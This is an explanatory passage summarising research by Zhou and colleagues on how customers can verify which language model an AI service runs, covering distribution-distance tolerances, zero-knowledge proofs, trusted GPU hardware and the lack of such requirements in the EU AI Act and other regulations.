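D is a measure of distance between two distributions of responses, and the tolerance ε allows for harmless differences such as rounding. (This ε is not the share of diluted requests in the earlier formula.)

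Zhou and colleagues leave D to be specified in the contract. One natural choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of responses. A certificate for M would then also apply to the service, with ε added to its bound on failures. If M fails on at most 1% of prompts and ε is 0.005, the service fails on at most 1.5%. For VALID's much stricter limits, such as 10⁻⁹, ε would have to be about as small, and no test with a few hundred requests could establish that.

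A published hash of the parameters would not be enough either, because it doesn't show that the hashed model produced a given response. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the parameters. Zhou and colleagues report that zkLLM produces such a proof in less than 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow for every chatbot response but could be fast enough for spot checks.

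Special hardware is much faster. Some graphics processors can run a model in a protected mode and produce evidence of which software they have loaded. This slows most requests by less than 7%. The customer then has to trust the hardware's design, and researchers have attacked the designs of other protected systems.

Both approaches require the provider's cooperation. Only one of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues examined lets customers check on their own which model is answering. This defence is a statistical comparison with the original weights, so it can't identify a model whose weights are secret. Zhou and colleagues found only seven studies on service integrity among the 120 they collected, and they caution that their collection is incomplete.

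Zhou and colleagues compared the European Union's AI Act with six other groups of standards and regulations, including American and Chinese ones. None of them requires a provider to let customers verify which model processed a request or how many tokens it used. The Act does require providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to test them against attacks and protect them from intruders, and it requires synthetic content to carry a machine-readable mark.
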